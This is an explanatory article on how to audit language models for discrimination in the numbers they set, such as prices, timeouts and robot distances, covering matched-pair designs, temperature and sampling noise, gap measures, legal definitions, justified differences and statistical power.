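# Measuring bias in the numbers that language models set

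## How language models set numbers, and what discrimination means there

Large language models are programs that continue a text, and people increasingly use them to produce numbers such as a price, a salary, a risk score or the distance a robot keeps from a person. Such a number is biased if it changes with someone's race, gender, age, disability or other protected trait when nothing relevant to the decision has changed. Suppose a buyer asks a model what to offer for a used bicycle and gives no detail except the seller's name, which is Jamal Washington in one version of the request and Logan Becker in the other. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) put requests of this kind to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, using twenty names that Americans associate with Black people and twenty that they associate with white people. The average offer was $74 for the first set and $154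 for the second.

Nyarko suggested in Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024) that models may learn this bias from classified adverts in their training text. If those adverts show lower prices for cars with Black sellers, a model becomes more likely to produce a lower figure after a Black-sounding name. This is a hypothesis because outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4's training data, but it fits the way these models produce numbers.

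### Digits, fields and fixed lists

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a short run of digits. For every token $v$ in its vocabulary the model computes a score $z_v$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, in the form that *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives:

$$P(x_{t+1}=v)=\frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{v'}\exp(z_{v'})}$$

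The software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. It generates a price the same way it generates a sentence. The number 150 may be one token or three, depending on the vocabulary. The procedure doesn't require a separate calculation of what the bicycle is worth. Some recent models write out their reasoning first, which may include a valuation, but the final figure is still drawn from a distribution that depends on all the text before it, including the seller's name.

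Often the number goes to a program and no person sees it. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request that runs a program and supplies its parameters, the quantities or settings it needs, such as a timeout in seconds for a web request. The model still generates the digits token by token, but the surrounding software reads and acts on them at once. A timeout could in principle vary with the name on an account, just as a price can vary with the name of a seller.

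It is also possible to do without free writing altogether. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan, a method for running a mobile robot in a kitchen. Their worry was that a model, asked for help with a spilled drink, might propose a vacuum cleaner that the robot does not have. So they gave the system a fixed list $\Pi$ of short skills, each with a text label $\ell_\pi$ such as "find a sponge". The language model computes $p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$, the probability of each label as the next step for the instruction $i$. A separate learned function estimates $p(c_\pi \mid s,\ell_\pi)$, the chance that the robot completes the skill from its current state $s$. The system multiplies the two and takes the skill with the highest product:

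$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s,\ell_\pi)\,p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

The robot carries out that skill, the system adds the skill's label to the text, and the calculation repeats until the chosen option is "done".

The options need not be actions. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, applied the same rule to the distance at which a robot should stand from someone, with the options CLOSE, MODERATE and FAR. Their prompt describes the person, for instance as German, and breaks off just before the distance. They assumed a robot that can manage every option equally well, which sets the feasibility term to 1 and leaves

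$$\ell^{*}=\arg\max_{\ell_\pi\in\ell_\Pi}\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

Here, only the wording of the request can move the robot nearer or farther, and the paper reports outputs consistent with discrimination across a range of such tasks. A designer would still have to assign a length in metres to each label, so the physical size of any gap depends on both the designer and the model.

### Temperature, and why the same request returns different numbers

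Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of each token. If $Q(x)$ is the model's original probability for token $x$, then a temperature of $t$ replaces it, in the formula from *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), with

$$Q^{t}(x)=\frac{Q(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_i Q(x_i)^{1/t}}$$

A temperature of $t=1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Higher values flatten the distribution, and as $t$ approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most likely token. For example, a hypothetical model might offer only two prices, $75 with probability 0.6 and $150 with probability 0.4. Those probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.45 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the model always answers $75.

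Running every test at temperature 0 appears to remove the noise, but it can hide a gap or exaggerate one. Suppose that a model offers either $75 or $150, and that changing the seller's name lowers the probability of $75 from 0.9 to 0.6. At temperature 1 the average offer rises from $82.50 to $105, but at temperature 0 both sellers get $75. If the change of name instead lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.4, the average rises by only $15, but the offer at temperature 0 jumps from $75 to $150. SayCan's argmax has the same property, because it keeps only the winning option and discards how close the others came. If a working system runs at temperature 0, its users do get that jump, so the sensible setting for an audit is the one the system uses.

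How much temperature matters in practice seems to vary a good deal. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which had models rate emotions on a scale, reports that *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found higher temperatures to

 alter the format and length of the answers far more than the ratings themselves. A rating scale has only a few steps, though, and an open-ended price leaves more room to wander. Models differ as well. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), a study of word associations, the largest model, Qwen, kept giving nearly the same responses even at temperature 2.

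Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers either. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines sent one model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The completions differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result, and a server changes that order depending on how many requests it is handling. When the team fixed the order, all 1,000 completions matched. In the first test, the completions were 1,000 tokens long and agreed on the first 102, so this effect is much less likely to change an answer that is only a price, one or two tokens long, unless the model reasons at length first.

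Auditors cannot set the temperature for many of the newest models. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation states that the model ignores custom values, and Google tells developers to remove the setting from their requests. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists the setting as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the manual of a software framework, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models from GPT-5.1 onwards return an error when a request sets the temperature, while Gemini silently ignores the value. The silent case is worse for an audit because someone who believes that the randomness is off may mistake ordinary noise for a gap between groups.

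### Advice, scores and control

The bicycle offer is advice, and the buyer can ignore it. A risk score also goes to a person, such as a loan officer, who weighs it with other information and makes the decision. But a controller's output directly sets how a machine, program or process behaves, and nobody reads the number before it takes effect. Most audits so far have tested models that advise or score, and few have tested a controller at work. Azeem and colleagues used a controller's decision rule, but they measured the probability that a model assigns to a piece of text.

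Results about advice may not carry over to controllers. A controller repeats its number with no one to overrule it, so a small gap is more serious. But the gap may also be smaller, because a controller's prompt may contain sensor readings or default values, and Salinas and colleagues found that a numerical reference point in the prompt removed most of the gaps they measured.

General-purpose models now work as controllers. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practiced each of ten tasks for five episodes, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package, but none got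 any laundry to stay in the washing machine. The scores measure task success and don't show how a robot would treat different people.

Language models can also control physical robots and operate ordinary software. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) described the earlier GPT-6 Astra navigating a government website and painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) compared ways of using that model on a two-armed robot. Direct control from camera images succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two tests, whereas choosing from predefined motions succeeded in 25% on the simpler one. If that pattern holds, robots will rely less on short lists of options like CLOSE and FAR, and audits built around such lists will cover less of what robots do. The long delay between a model's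 commands is still an obstacle, according to *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website that also questions the model's reliability where safety is at stake.

### What the law counts as discrimination

Salinas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of discrimination in US law. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, and it generally involves intent. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. In the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, because the rule disproportionately excluded Black employees and the company could not show that a diploma was relevant to the job. The law forbids disparate impact less broadly than disparate treatment. The Constitution does not generally forbid it, but particular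 statutes do in areas such as employment, credit and housing.

Direct discrimination is the European and British term for disparate treatment. Azeem and colleagues define it as worse treatment because of a personal characteristic such as gender or disability, but they mistakenly give the American equivalent as "disparate impacts."

The American categories are hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear what intent would mean for a program. Names are also only a proxy for race, so an experiment that varies names measures their effect rather than the effect of race itself. Salinas and colleagues therefore say their results could support a claim of disparate impact, though they note that some legal scholars disagree. Stating the trait in the prompt removes the need for a proxy but does not resolve the question of intent.

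Another question is whether a difference in treatment can be justified. Nyarko's example, in the interview with Stanford HAI, is a financial chatbot that gives more cautious advice to customers with Black-sounding names. Such customers have less money on average, and cautious advice suits people with less money, so the difference might even leave customers better satisfied. Nyarko says a company should adopt such a practice only by conscious decision. One could go further and object that the chatbot can't tell from the average how much a particular customer has saved, and could ask the customer instead.

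### The audit experiment

The method for detecting unequal treatment is older than language models. From the civil rights era onwards, researchers sent out pairs of testers who looked and behaved alike except for their race or gender, and compared the homes or jobs that each was offered. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used résumés instead of testers. They answered job advertisements and varied only the applicant's name, using names such as Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal.

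Audits of language models follow the same design. The researcher writes a matched pair: two inputs that are identical except for the identity cue, the word that states or suggests a protected trait. Prompts can match more closely than human testers, and a researcher can send the same prompt hundreds of times. Salinas and colleagues used names as their cue partly because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated a person's race. They also asked for amounts, reasoning that a yes-or-no question may be too coarse. For example, a model could recommend making an offer to both sellers but suggest a lower amount for one of them.

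No one can detect any of this from a single number. An offer of $75 for a used bicycle is plausible, and the seller cannot know what the same request would have returned under another name. A single matched pair is also weak evidence. If the invented model described earlier offers $75 with probability 0.6 and $150 with probability 0.4 to every seller, two independent requests will still return different prices 48% of the time. If the probability of $75 is instead 0.9 for one seller and 0.6 for the other, the model treats them differently, but the two prices will still match in 58% of pairs. Salinas and colleagues therefore sent each prompt 100 times for each of their forty names, which produced 168,000 responses across 42 versions of the question.

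## Measures of unequal numbers and what each one shows

The same matched outputs can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. Suppose a model suggests what a buyer should offer for a used bicycle. An auditor words the request in four ways and tries each wording with a seller's name from each of three sets, A, B and C, which signal three ethnic groups, keeping everything else the same. The offers below, in dollars, are invented.

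| Wording | Names A | Names B | Names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 85 | 60 |
| 2 | 110 | 105 | 140 |
| 3 | 90 | 85 | 140 |
| 4 | 110 | 105 | 60 |
| Average | 100 | 95 | 100 |

The model always offers B sellers $5 less than A sellers. C sellers get the same average offer as A sellers, but their offers range from $60 to $140.

### The size of a gap

The signed gap is the average for one group minus the average for another:

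$$G_{AB}=\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B$$

It comes to 5 for A and B. For A and C it is 0, because C sellers lose 30 and 50 dollars in two of the wordings and gain the same amounts in the other two. The unsigned gap averages the size of each difference, whichever way it points:

$$U_{AB}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_{A,i}-x_{B,i}\right|$$

Here $i$ indexes the $n$ wordings. The unsigned gap is 5 for A and B and 40 for A and C, so it shows the erratic treatment of C sellers that the signed gap misses. But it cannot be negative, so randomness alone makes it positive.

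Whether five dollars is a lot depends partly on how much the offers vary anyway. The standardised gap divides the signed gap by the standard deviation $s$ of the outputs, which is roughly their typical distance from their group's average:

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B}{s}$$

For A and B, $s$ is 10 and $d$ is 0.5, but $s$ depends on what the auditor tested. If the test had mixed cheap bicycles with expensive ones, $s$ might have been several hundred dollars and the same gap would have seemed negligible. The same problem arose in *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models score invented job applicants, borrowers and patients. Differences between the profiles made up 77 to 100 percent of the variance in the scores, so the paper compares group effects with the variation between repeated calls on identical input.

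A percentage makes it possible to compare different currencies and units. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, needed one because their 39,150 prompts ask for Indian salaries, raises, counter-offers and freelance prices. For two matched outputs $S_a$ and $S_b$ they compute the relative pair gap:

$$\Delta\%=\frac{|S_a-S_b|}{(S_a+S_b)/2}\times 100$$

The difference between two groups' numbers, divided by their midpoint, averages 5.2% for A and B and 41.6% for A and C in the invented table. Dividing by the midpoint gives the same answer whichever group comes first. In the first wording, A's offer of $90 is 50% above C's $60, and C's is 33% below A's, but the formula gives 40% either way. The formula suits quantities with a true zero, such as prices and distances. On a rating scale, the result depends on where the numbering starts. Ratings of 1 and 2 differ by 67%, but if the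 designer had numbered the same two steps 11 and 12, they would differ by 9%.

An average can also hide a few very large gaps among many small ones. Nair and colleagues therefore report the share of the $N$ matched pairs whose gap exceeds a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\text{Violation@}\tau=\frac{|\{i:\Delta_i\%>\tau\}|}{N}\times 100$$

With a tolerance of 10%, the share of pairs that fail is zero for A and B and 100% for A and C. With a tolerance of 5%, half of the A and B pairs also fail, because the $5 shortfall is 5.7% of the lower offer and 4.7% of the higher one. Nair and colleagues chose 10% in advance but don't claim that it is the line between fair and unfair. A small shortfall will always fall within a generous tolerance, even if it affects every member of a group.

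### Whether the same group keeps losing

Kendall's $W$ measures whether groups keep the same order from one prompt to the next. The auditor ranks the $k$ groups within each of $m$ prompts, adds up each group's ranks to get a total $R_j$, and checks how far the totals lie from their mean $\bar{R}$:

$$W=\frac{12\sum_{j=1}^{k}(R_j-\bar{R})^2}{m^2(k^3-k)}$$

If every prompt puts the groups in the same order, $W$ is 1. If the totals are all equal, it is 0. In the invented table, with the lowest offer ranked 1, the totals are 10 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C, so

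$$W=\frac{12\,(4+4+0)}{16\times 24}=0.25$$

That is exactly the value expected by chance, which is $1/m$ for $m$ unrelated rankings. So $W$ shows no pattern here, even though B sellers get less than A sellers every time, because the erratic offers to C sellers scramble the ranking. When $W$ is calculated for A and B alone, it is 1.

The chance level also affects how to interpret a given $W$. In the salary questions that Nair and colleagues asked, each model ranked the identities in 54 settings per language, so the chance level is near 0.02. A $W$ of 0.25 would be no higher than chance with four rankings, but with 54 it indicates an order that recurs, although many prompts depart from it.

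For pairs that they chose in advance, such as Brahmin and Dalit, Nair and colleagues also report a canonical pair gap, which keeps its sign:

$$\text{CPG}\%=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{ref}}-\bar{x}_{\text{comp}}}{(\bar{x}_{\text{ref}}+\bar{x}_{\text{comp}})/2}\times 100$$

Alongside it they give sign-consistency, the percentage of matched prompts in which the reference group gets strictly more. With A as the reference, B has a gap of 5.1% and a sign-consistency of 100%, while C has a gap of zero and a sign-consistency of 50%. For readers who want the worst case, their maximum observed gap searches all pairs of groups:

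$$\text{MOG}\%=\max_{(i,j)}\frac{|\bar{x}_i-\bar{x}_j|}{(\bar{x}_i+\bar{x}_j)/2}\times 100$$

This measure is also only 5.1% in the invented table. It compares averages, so, like the signed gap, it doesn't show the swings in C's offers.

Real models fail in both ways. Nair and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 had moderate gaps and the most stable ordering, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Sarvam 105B had much larger gaps and little stable ordering. Morla and colleagues measured the range in each matched set, which is the highest score minus the lowest across six groups of names. When the open model Llama 3.1 8B was told to reason before scoring job applicants, the range was 1.89 times what noise would produce, but no group was consistently high or low. Morla and colleagues advise discounting that result because the model's scores barely varied between repeated calls. In four other hiring tests,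 the range was no wider than noise would produce, but the order of the groups was more consistent than chance would produce. Names that signal white men scored lowest in all four, and the highest and lowest group averages were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale.

A range also needs care because it grows with the number of groups. Six draws from one normal distribution span on average 2.25 times the distance between two draws. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues divided a six-group range by the difference between two repeated runs, got about 2.4, and took it for substantial disparity, but almost all of that ratio came from comparing six values with two.

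### Spread and tails

Quantile gaps compare groups at the same position in their distributions. They are useful because a person who sells one bicycle gets one offer, and the group's average doesn't help a C seller who is offered $60. At the 25th percentile, A sellers get $90 and C sellers get $60, a gap of $30. At the 75th percentile, A sellers get $110 and C sellers get $140, a gap of minus $30. For a controller, the extreme values can be the whole problem. If a robot keeps an average distance of one metre from every group, but its distance from one group varies between 0.2 and 1.8 metres, only that group is at risk of a collision.

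The Wasserstein distance condenses the quantile gaps into one number. If $Q_A(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of group A's outputs fall, the 1-Wasserstein distance is

$$D_1=\int_0^1 |Q_A(p)-Q_B(p)|\,dp$$

If the columns have equal numbers of outputs, one can sort each column, pair the values in order, and average the differences. This gives 5 for A and B and 30 for A and C. *Sublinear Algorithms for Wasserstein and Total Variation Distances* (2025) connects the measure to a fairness standard called strong demographic parity, which requires the same share of every group to pass any cutoff set on a score. A bound on the largest distance between any two groups also bounds violations of that standard.

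A variant that squares the differences separates a shift in the average from a change in spread. For two normal distributions with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, it is

$$D_2^2=(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2+(\sigma_A-\sigma_B)^2$$

*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) uses a version for several scores at once to tell whether advice to different personas differs in its average content or in its variability. In the bicycle table, A and B give 25 + 0, a pure shift. A and C give 0 + 900, a pure difference in spread. (The offers aren't normally distributed, but the formula is exact here because each column is a shifted or stretched copy of the others, in a different order.)

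However, sorting the offers discards the information about which ones were matched. Suppose a fourth set of names, D, gets offers of 110, 90, 110 and 90. Its distribution is identical to A's, so both Wasserstein distances are zero, even though every offer changes by $20 when the name changes. Only measures that compare matched outputs detect this change. It is less clear whether D sellers have grounds for complaint, since they gain as often as they lose and a rerun with A's own names might move the offers just as much.

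| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap (A minus the other) | 5 | 0 |
| Unsigned gap | 5 | 40 |
| Standardised gap, $d$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average relative pair gap | 5.2% | 41.6% |
| Pairs more than 10% apart | 0% | 100% |
| Kendall's $W$ for the pair alone | 1 | 0 |
| Quantile gaps, 25th and 75th percentile | 5 and 5 | 30 and −30 |
| 1-Wasserstein distance | 5 | 30 |

An audit that reported only signed gaps would miss the problem with how the model treats C sellers, and one that reported only violations of a 10% tolerance would miss the problem with how it treats B sellers. Reporting a signed gap, an unsigned gap and some measure of consistency together would catch both.

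### Who gains from a low number

The sign of a gap shows who got the smaller number, but that person is not always worse off. When a buyer asks what to offer for a bicycle, a low figure hurts the seller, who is the person named, and helps the buyer. If the prompt had named the buyer instead, the same low figure would favour the person named. In the questions that Salinas and colleagues asked about athletes, a lower number is better for the athlete, because the model predicts a draft position and the best position is number 1.

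An identity cue can describe the user, somebody the user asks about, or a character that the model has to play. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) describes the user, for instance with a line of stored memory that gives the user's name. Such a test shows whether people get different answers to the same question. Most of the prompts by Nair and colleagues also describe the user, but their questions about freelance work vary either the identity of the vendor who asks what to charge or the identity of the customer. A higher quote brings the vendor more money, provided the customer accepts, but costs the customer more, so an auditor who pooled the two kinds of question would be adding gains to losses.

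Persona prompts instead measure how the model portrays a person. If a model told to answer as a 70-year-old woman asks for a low salary, the number may reflect a stereotype, but it lowers nobody's pay unless someone applies it to a real person.

The same problem arises when a model chooses between people. For *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a Manhattan Institute report, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman, and repeated each choice with the genders swapped. The models picked the woman 56.4% of the time when selection meant something good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and 48.7% of the time when it meant a layoff or an eviction. The average of the two rates, about 52.5%, doesn't show whether women were advantaged or disadvantaged, because it combines choices where being picked was good with choices where it was bad.

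With robots, people can disagree about which direction is harmful. Azeem and colleagues counted FAR as the harmful distance, LOW as the harmful rescue priority and HIGH as the harmful security risk, but acknowledged that harm depends on personal viewpoint and social context. Some people, for example, would prefer a robot to stay away. The rescue task was harder to judge, because GPT-3.5 tended to give low priority to people described as white or nondisabled. Azeem and colleagues call this "positive" direct discrimination because disasters hit excluded groups harder, but they add that giving people a low priority instead of a medium one could show a lack of care for them. Their uniformity score, which uses the Jensen-Shannon distance to measure how evenly harmful outputs fall across groups, depends on all these judgements.

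Before averaging across tasks, researchers can recode outputs so that a higher value is always better for the person named. This works for salaries and prices but not for counter-offers, because asking for more can raise someone's pay or lose them the job.

### What a swapped name or label proves

Even a consistent gap that clearly disadvantages one group doesn't show what caused it. Salinas and colleagues interpret their gaps as adverse impact, not disparate treatment, because a name may suggest a person's class, age or birthplace as well as their race.

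Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their audit, with no other information. The volunteers recognised the intended race every time, but they also rated the Black-sounding names as lower in social status 56% of the time, and never did so for the white-sounding ones. In 95% of ratings of the Hispanic names, they assumed the person was born abroad, so Morla and colleagues refuse to interpret any result for those names as an effect of race. The raters were a small convenience sample, but the pattern is unsurprising. Models make a similar association. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), when the cue was a name, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave "lower-class" as the social status of a Black person 12% of the time and of a white person 4% of the time. What a name suggests can also vary by language or community. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) notes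 that Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French, and that Sameer suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others.

Even if a model associates a name with class, class may not explain the gap. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) treats the association and its effect on decisions as separate findings. An auditor who finds that a model links a surname to an elite university still has to show that the link affects a decision. To separate race from class, the auditor would have to vary race among names of equal perceived status.

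A more basic objection comes from the law professors Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes, whom Salinas and colleagues cite as dissenters. They argue that employment law should protect an applicant whom an employer regards as Black because of a name, whatever the applicant's actual race. On this view it doesn't matter that the name is only a proxy, since discrimination ordinarily works through what people perceive. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow go further and describe race as a bundle of things that may include class and neighbourhood. If they are right, an experiment that strips out class removes part of race rather than isolating it.

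Azeem and colleagues' prompts describe a person as Black, blind or German instead of using a name, and they treat a worse output as consistent with direct discrimination. A model may still infer someone's class, but if only the label changed, any difference in that inference must have come from the label, whereas with a name it could have come from some other feature of the name. If the model uses a seller's race to infer that the seller is poor, and then offers less, it is still treating the seller differently because of race.

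One problem with labels is that the result depends on the word chosen. Mistral 7B, one of the two models that Azeem and colleagues tested, predicted a dirty room much more strongly for a person described as "gypsy" than for a "Romani" person, although both words refer to the same people. A label swap therefore measures the effect of a word and its associations, just as a name swap measures the effect of a name. Another problem is that labels state the protected trait explicitly. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) ran the same decisions with labels and with names, and computed net bias as the percentage of decisions favouring a group minus the percentage against it. For most models, net bias fell when names replaced labels. An audit that uses labels may therefore partly measure how a model behaves when the trait is explicit.

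These differences are large enough to change an audit's conclusion. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, and found that conclusions about bias varied with the kind of cue. The form of the question matters as well. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran in hiring, lending and medical triage, in which only the name differed between applications. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and whether the model was asked for a rating or a ranking had effects comparable to those of the names.

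The best cue for testing a controller is probably the one that will appear in its real input. A program that sets timeouts may see account names, so swapping names reproduces what its users will experience, whichever part of the name causes the difference. If a robot's camera software passes on labels such as "elderly man", the test should swap those labels. Azeem and colleagues defend their labels similarly, arguing that robots may pick up such descriptions from conversation or computer vision, and that some published robot designs already take personal characteristics as an input.

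### When a difference is justified

If a hospital delivery robot drives at 1 metre per second but slows to 0.6 when it passes a frail person, a matched pair that differs only in the word "frail" will show a signed gap of 0.4 metres per second and perfect consistency. Few people would call that discrimination, although frailty can amount to a disability.

One defense of the robot is that it treats everyone equally. Rozado calls this individual fairness, which requires a system to treat people the same whatever group they belong to. Under this standard, the robot may follow any rule based on relevant facts, such as how fast someone walks or how steadily they stand, but not a rule based on age or disability itself. A fit 80-year-old should then get the same speed as a fit 30-year-old. Rozado recommends hiding gender and ethnicity from systems that choose between people, while still monitoring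 outcomes for each group.

On the accommodation view, it is unfair to ignore that the same speed is less safe for a person who needs three seconds to step aside than for a person who needs one. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) make the general case in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. Of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that they reviewed, 32 assume that a fair model treats all groups alike. They object that the law sometimes requires different treatment. For example, a clothing shop that bans headgear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law requires it to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab.

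Their own benchmark has eight parts, each with 1,000 questions where groups call for different answers and 1,000 where they don't. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers on the questions that call for a distinction, so a model that always treats groups alike scores zero. A companion measure tracks whether the model draws distinctions only where it should. Wang and colleagues also separate questions of fact from questions of value, and they accept that people may reject the values in their tests. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses only the value questions, because a wrong answer about a fact may reflect ignorance rather than a failure to see that groups differ. The robot example involves both kinds, since how long a frail person needs to step aside is a question of fact and how much delay other patients should bear for it is a question of value.

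The two views would mostly approve the same robot, one that responds to need. An auditor can check for this by varying age and frailty separately. This test would distinguish a robot that drives at 0.6 metres per second past anyone old and 1 past anyone young from one that drives at 0.6 past anyone frail and 1 past anyone fit. Records from a working hospital might not distinguish them. If eight in ten older patients and one in ten younger ones are frail, the robot that responds to frailty will average 0.68 metres per second near older patients and 0.96 near younger ones, a gap of 0.28 even though it ignores age. In legal terms, this is a neutral practice with an unequal effect, and the defence for it is that the slower speed prevents injuries.

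The views lead to different behavior when the robot cannot observe the need. A deaf patient may not hear a warning tone, and the robot cannot tell this from how the patient walks. Under the accommodation view, the robot could use the label "deaf" and slow down. Under a strict version of equal treatment, it would not need the label, because it would slow down for everybody or flash a light as well as sounding a tone. Salinas and colleagues list stigma and paternalism among the drawbacks of using the label. Azeem and colleagues note that disabled people regard displays of pity as harmful, and a robot that slows down for every wheelchair user could seem to be displaying pity. If the robot has time, it could often resolve the question by asking the patient.

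## Sampling noise, sample size and statistical power

The measures described so far compare averages, but an auditor can only estimate those averages from a limited number of answers. Suppose a software agent sets a timeout, the number of seconds a program waits for a server before giving up, each time it handles a customer's request, and that these timeouts average 30 seconds with a standard deviation of 6. The auditor wants to detect a gap of 1.5 seconds between customers with one set of names and those with another. That gap is a quarter of the standard deviation, so the standardised gap $d$ is 0.25. Random variation can easily hide a gap of that size, or produce one where none exists.

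### How many draws a gap needs

Suppose the auditor collects $n$ independent timeouts for each group. The measured difference between the two averages will vary from one audit to the next. Its standard deviation, which statisticians call the standard error, is

$$SE=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the timeouts. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces such a difference only 5% of the time. But a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, since the measured difference falls short of the true one as often as it overshoots.

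Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists, and the usual target is 80%. To reach it, the true gap $\delta$ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So the smallest gap that the test reliably detects is

$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

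and solving for $n$, with $d=\delta/\sigma$, gives

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The timeout audit needs about 250 draws per group. Because $d$ is squared, a gap half as large needs four times as many.

| True gap in seconds | $d$ | Draws per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.14 | 800 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 250 |
| 3.4 | 0.56 | 50 |
| 4.3 | 0.72 | 30 |

With 30 draws per group, the auditor would detect the 1.5-second gap only 16% of the time. The standard error would be 1.55 seconds, so a difference would have to exceed 3 seconds to be significant. Any significant result in the right direction would therefore make the gap look at least twice as large as it is.

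*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) suggests that low power may explain why some studies of algorithmic bias conflict. If two auditors each tested the timeout agent with 30 draws per group, they would reach different verdicts about 27% of the time. In most of the other cases, both would miss the gap.

Auditors of language models can usually collect more outputs, but someone who studies records of real users can't make the groups larger. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) computes, for a group of a given size, the smallest share of bad outcomes that would count as evidence against the system. For very small groups, even a 100% share is not enough. If half of all customers' requests fail, the requests of four customers will all fail by chance one time in sixteen (about 6%), so a group of four can't produce a result that is significant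 at 5%.

### Unsigned gaps without any bias

Even when the model ignores names completely, the unsigned gap has a floor, because two independent draws from the same normal distribution differ on average by

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx1.13\,\sigma$$

For the timeouts, this noise floor is 6.8 seconds. A real gap of 1.5 seconds would raise the figure only to 6.9, so an auditor who compared single draws and ignored the direction of the difference would hardly notice it. Averaging $n$ draws for each name before comparing divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. The floor falls to about 1.4 seconds with 25 draws and about 0.4 with 250.

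*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups overestimate the true variation because they also count sampling noise. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) estimated how large an effect noise alone can produce in simulated survey respondents. It swapped one field of each profile, such as gender, and divided the average change in the answers by the standard deviation of the changes. With 100 respondents and only run-to-run noise, the absolute value of this ratio averaged about 0.09, close to the 0.08 expected by chance, so an effect size of 0.1 in such a test would be very weak evidence of a real effect.

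### Placebo pairs

A placebo pair is two inputs that differ in a detail that should not matter and signals no protected trait. For the timeout agent, the auditor could change the customer's order number, or write "get the file" instead of "fetch the file". The auditor runs these pairs the same way as the matched pairs and compares the two unsigned gaps. If changing the name moves the timeout by 8 seconds on average and changing the order number moves it by 6.8, only the extra 1.2 seconds might be due to identity.

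A simpler baseline is to send the identical prompt twice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls comparing two samples from one unchanged model a null test. The test shows how much of an apparent difference is noise. But repeating a prompt doesn't measure how much harmless rewording changes a model's answers, and that effect can be large. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the rate was 14.1%. In a second experiment, with triage questions and two Llama models, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the noise from repeated sampling, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with a paraphrase.

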